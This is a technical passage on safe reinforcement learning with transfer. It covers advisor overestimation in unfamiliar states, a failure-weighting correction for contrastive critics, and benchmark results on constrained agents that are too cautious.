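An advisor's value estimate for an unfamiliar state is partly a guess, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions the advisor has overestimated. A predicted return well above what the agent then collects is a sign of this problem. To measure the gap, the engineer can start simulated episodes in a sample of states from the target task, let the advisor act, and compare the returns with its predictions. If the learner acts instead, the gap also includes the difference between the two policies.

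The engineer can then group the states by how closely they resemble the source data. If the advisor overestimates returns by 1 in familiar states and by 30 in unfamiliar ones, unfamiliarity is the likely cause. The learner should ignore the advice in unfamiliar states or use a more cautious estimate. If the error is also large in familiar states, the source training may be the problem.

Li and colleagues describe a fault of this kind in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a critic to recognise which goals an action leads to. The critic learns from states that the robot reached later in the episode. If the robot fails, only the states before the failure remain, and the usual method gives them the same total weight as the states of a long, safe episode. An action that reaches the goal and then causes a crash can therefore look as good as one that keeps the robot there safely.

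The correct total weight of the remaining states is

1 − γᴸ

where L is the number of steps before the failure. With γ = 0.99, the weight is about 0.096 for 10 steps and 0.87 for 200 steps. Giving both a weight of 1 exaggerates the short episode by a factor of more than 10, and the long one by only 1.15. Early in training, most episodes end in failure, so the agent may keep learning from its own dangerous behaviour.

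The correction multiplies each training example by its correct weight. It also trains a small network to predict this weight for every action, so that the policy favours actions after which the robot survives longer. Across 12 simulated tasks with five training runs each, the corrected method improved survival. In every task, the robots spent about as much time at the goal as without the correction, or more, and in nine tasks they spent clearly more. The experiments did not involve transfer, but an advisor with the uncorrected critic would pass its errors on to the learner, including in states it had visited often.

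### Caution that costs too much

A learner can also avoid danger so strongly that it does little else. The signs are a cost far below the limit and a low return. In the gridworld of El Hajj Chehade and colleagues, for example, a cautious learner appears to have failed mostly because it never reached the goal. Low cost may mean less harm, but it becomes a problem if the learner gives up much of its task for little or no gain in safety.

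Tomilin and colleagues tested whether transfer could help on the hardest level of their benchmark. They first trained an agent without a cost limit for half of the allowed steps. A constrained algorithm then started from that agent's network and trained for the other half. They also tried a curriculum, in which the agent trained on the easier levels first. Both methods used the same total number of steps as direct training.

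| Task | Start from an agent trained without a limit | Start on easier levels |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal: reach targets among hazards | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reacher: move an arm to a target | All methods but one exceeded the cost limit | Better for all methods but one |
| Walker Pathway: walk without stepping on hazards | Helped | Helped |
| Humanoid Height: move forward under a low ceiling | No benefit | Helped |

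In Walker Pathway, agents that trained directly on the hardest level were too cautious and used little of the cost they were allowed. Agents that started from the unconstrained network used that allowance better, which improved the balance between return and cost but did not reduce harm. In Reacher, starting from an agent that ignored danger seems to have made caution harder to learn.

The source training took place in the target task itself, so this tests reusing a network rather than moving values to a new task. Any harm during the first half therefore also happened in the target task. Agents trained without a cost limit ended above the limit of 25 on all eight of the hardest tasks. Outside a simulator, these violations would have to count against the method.

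To find the cause of excessive caution, an engineer can raise the cost limit in a simulator and retrain the learner. Tomilin and colleagues tested one constrained algorithm with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Raising the limit increased the return in every task, but by much less than lowering it reduced the return. If a higher limit changes the behaviour of a learner trained from scratch but not that of an advised learner, the caution probably comes from the advice. The engineer can then remove the advisor's warnings one region at a time. If the return rises and failures do not, the warning in that region was unnecessary.
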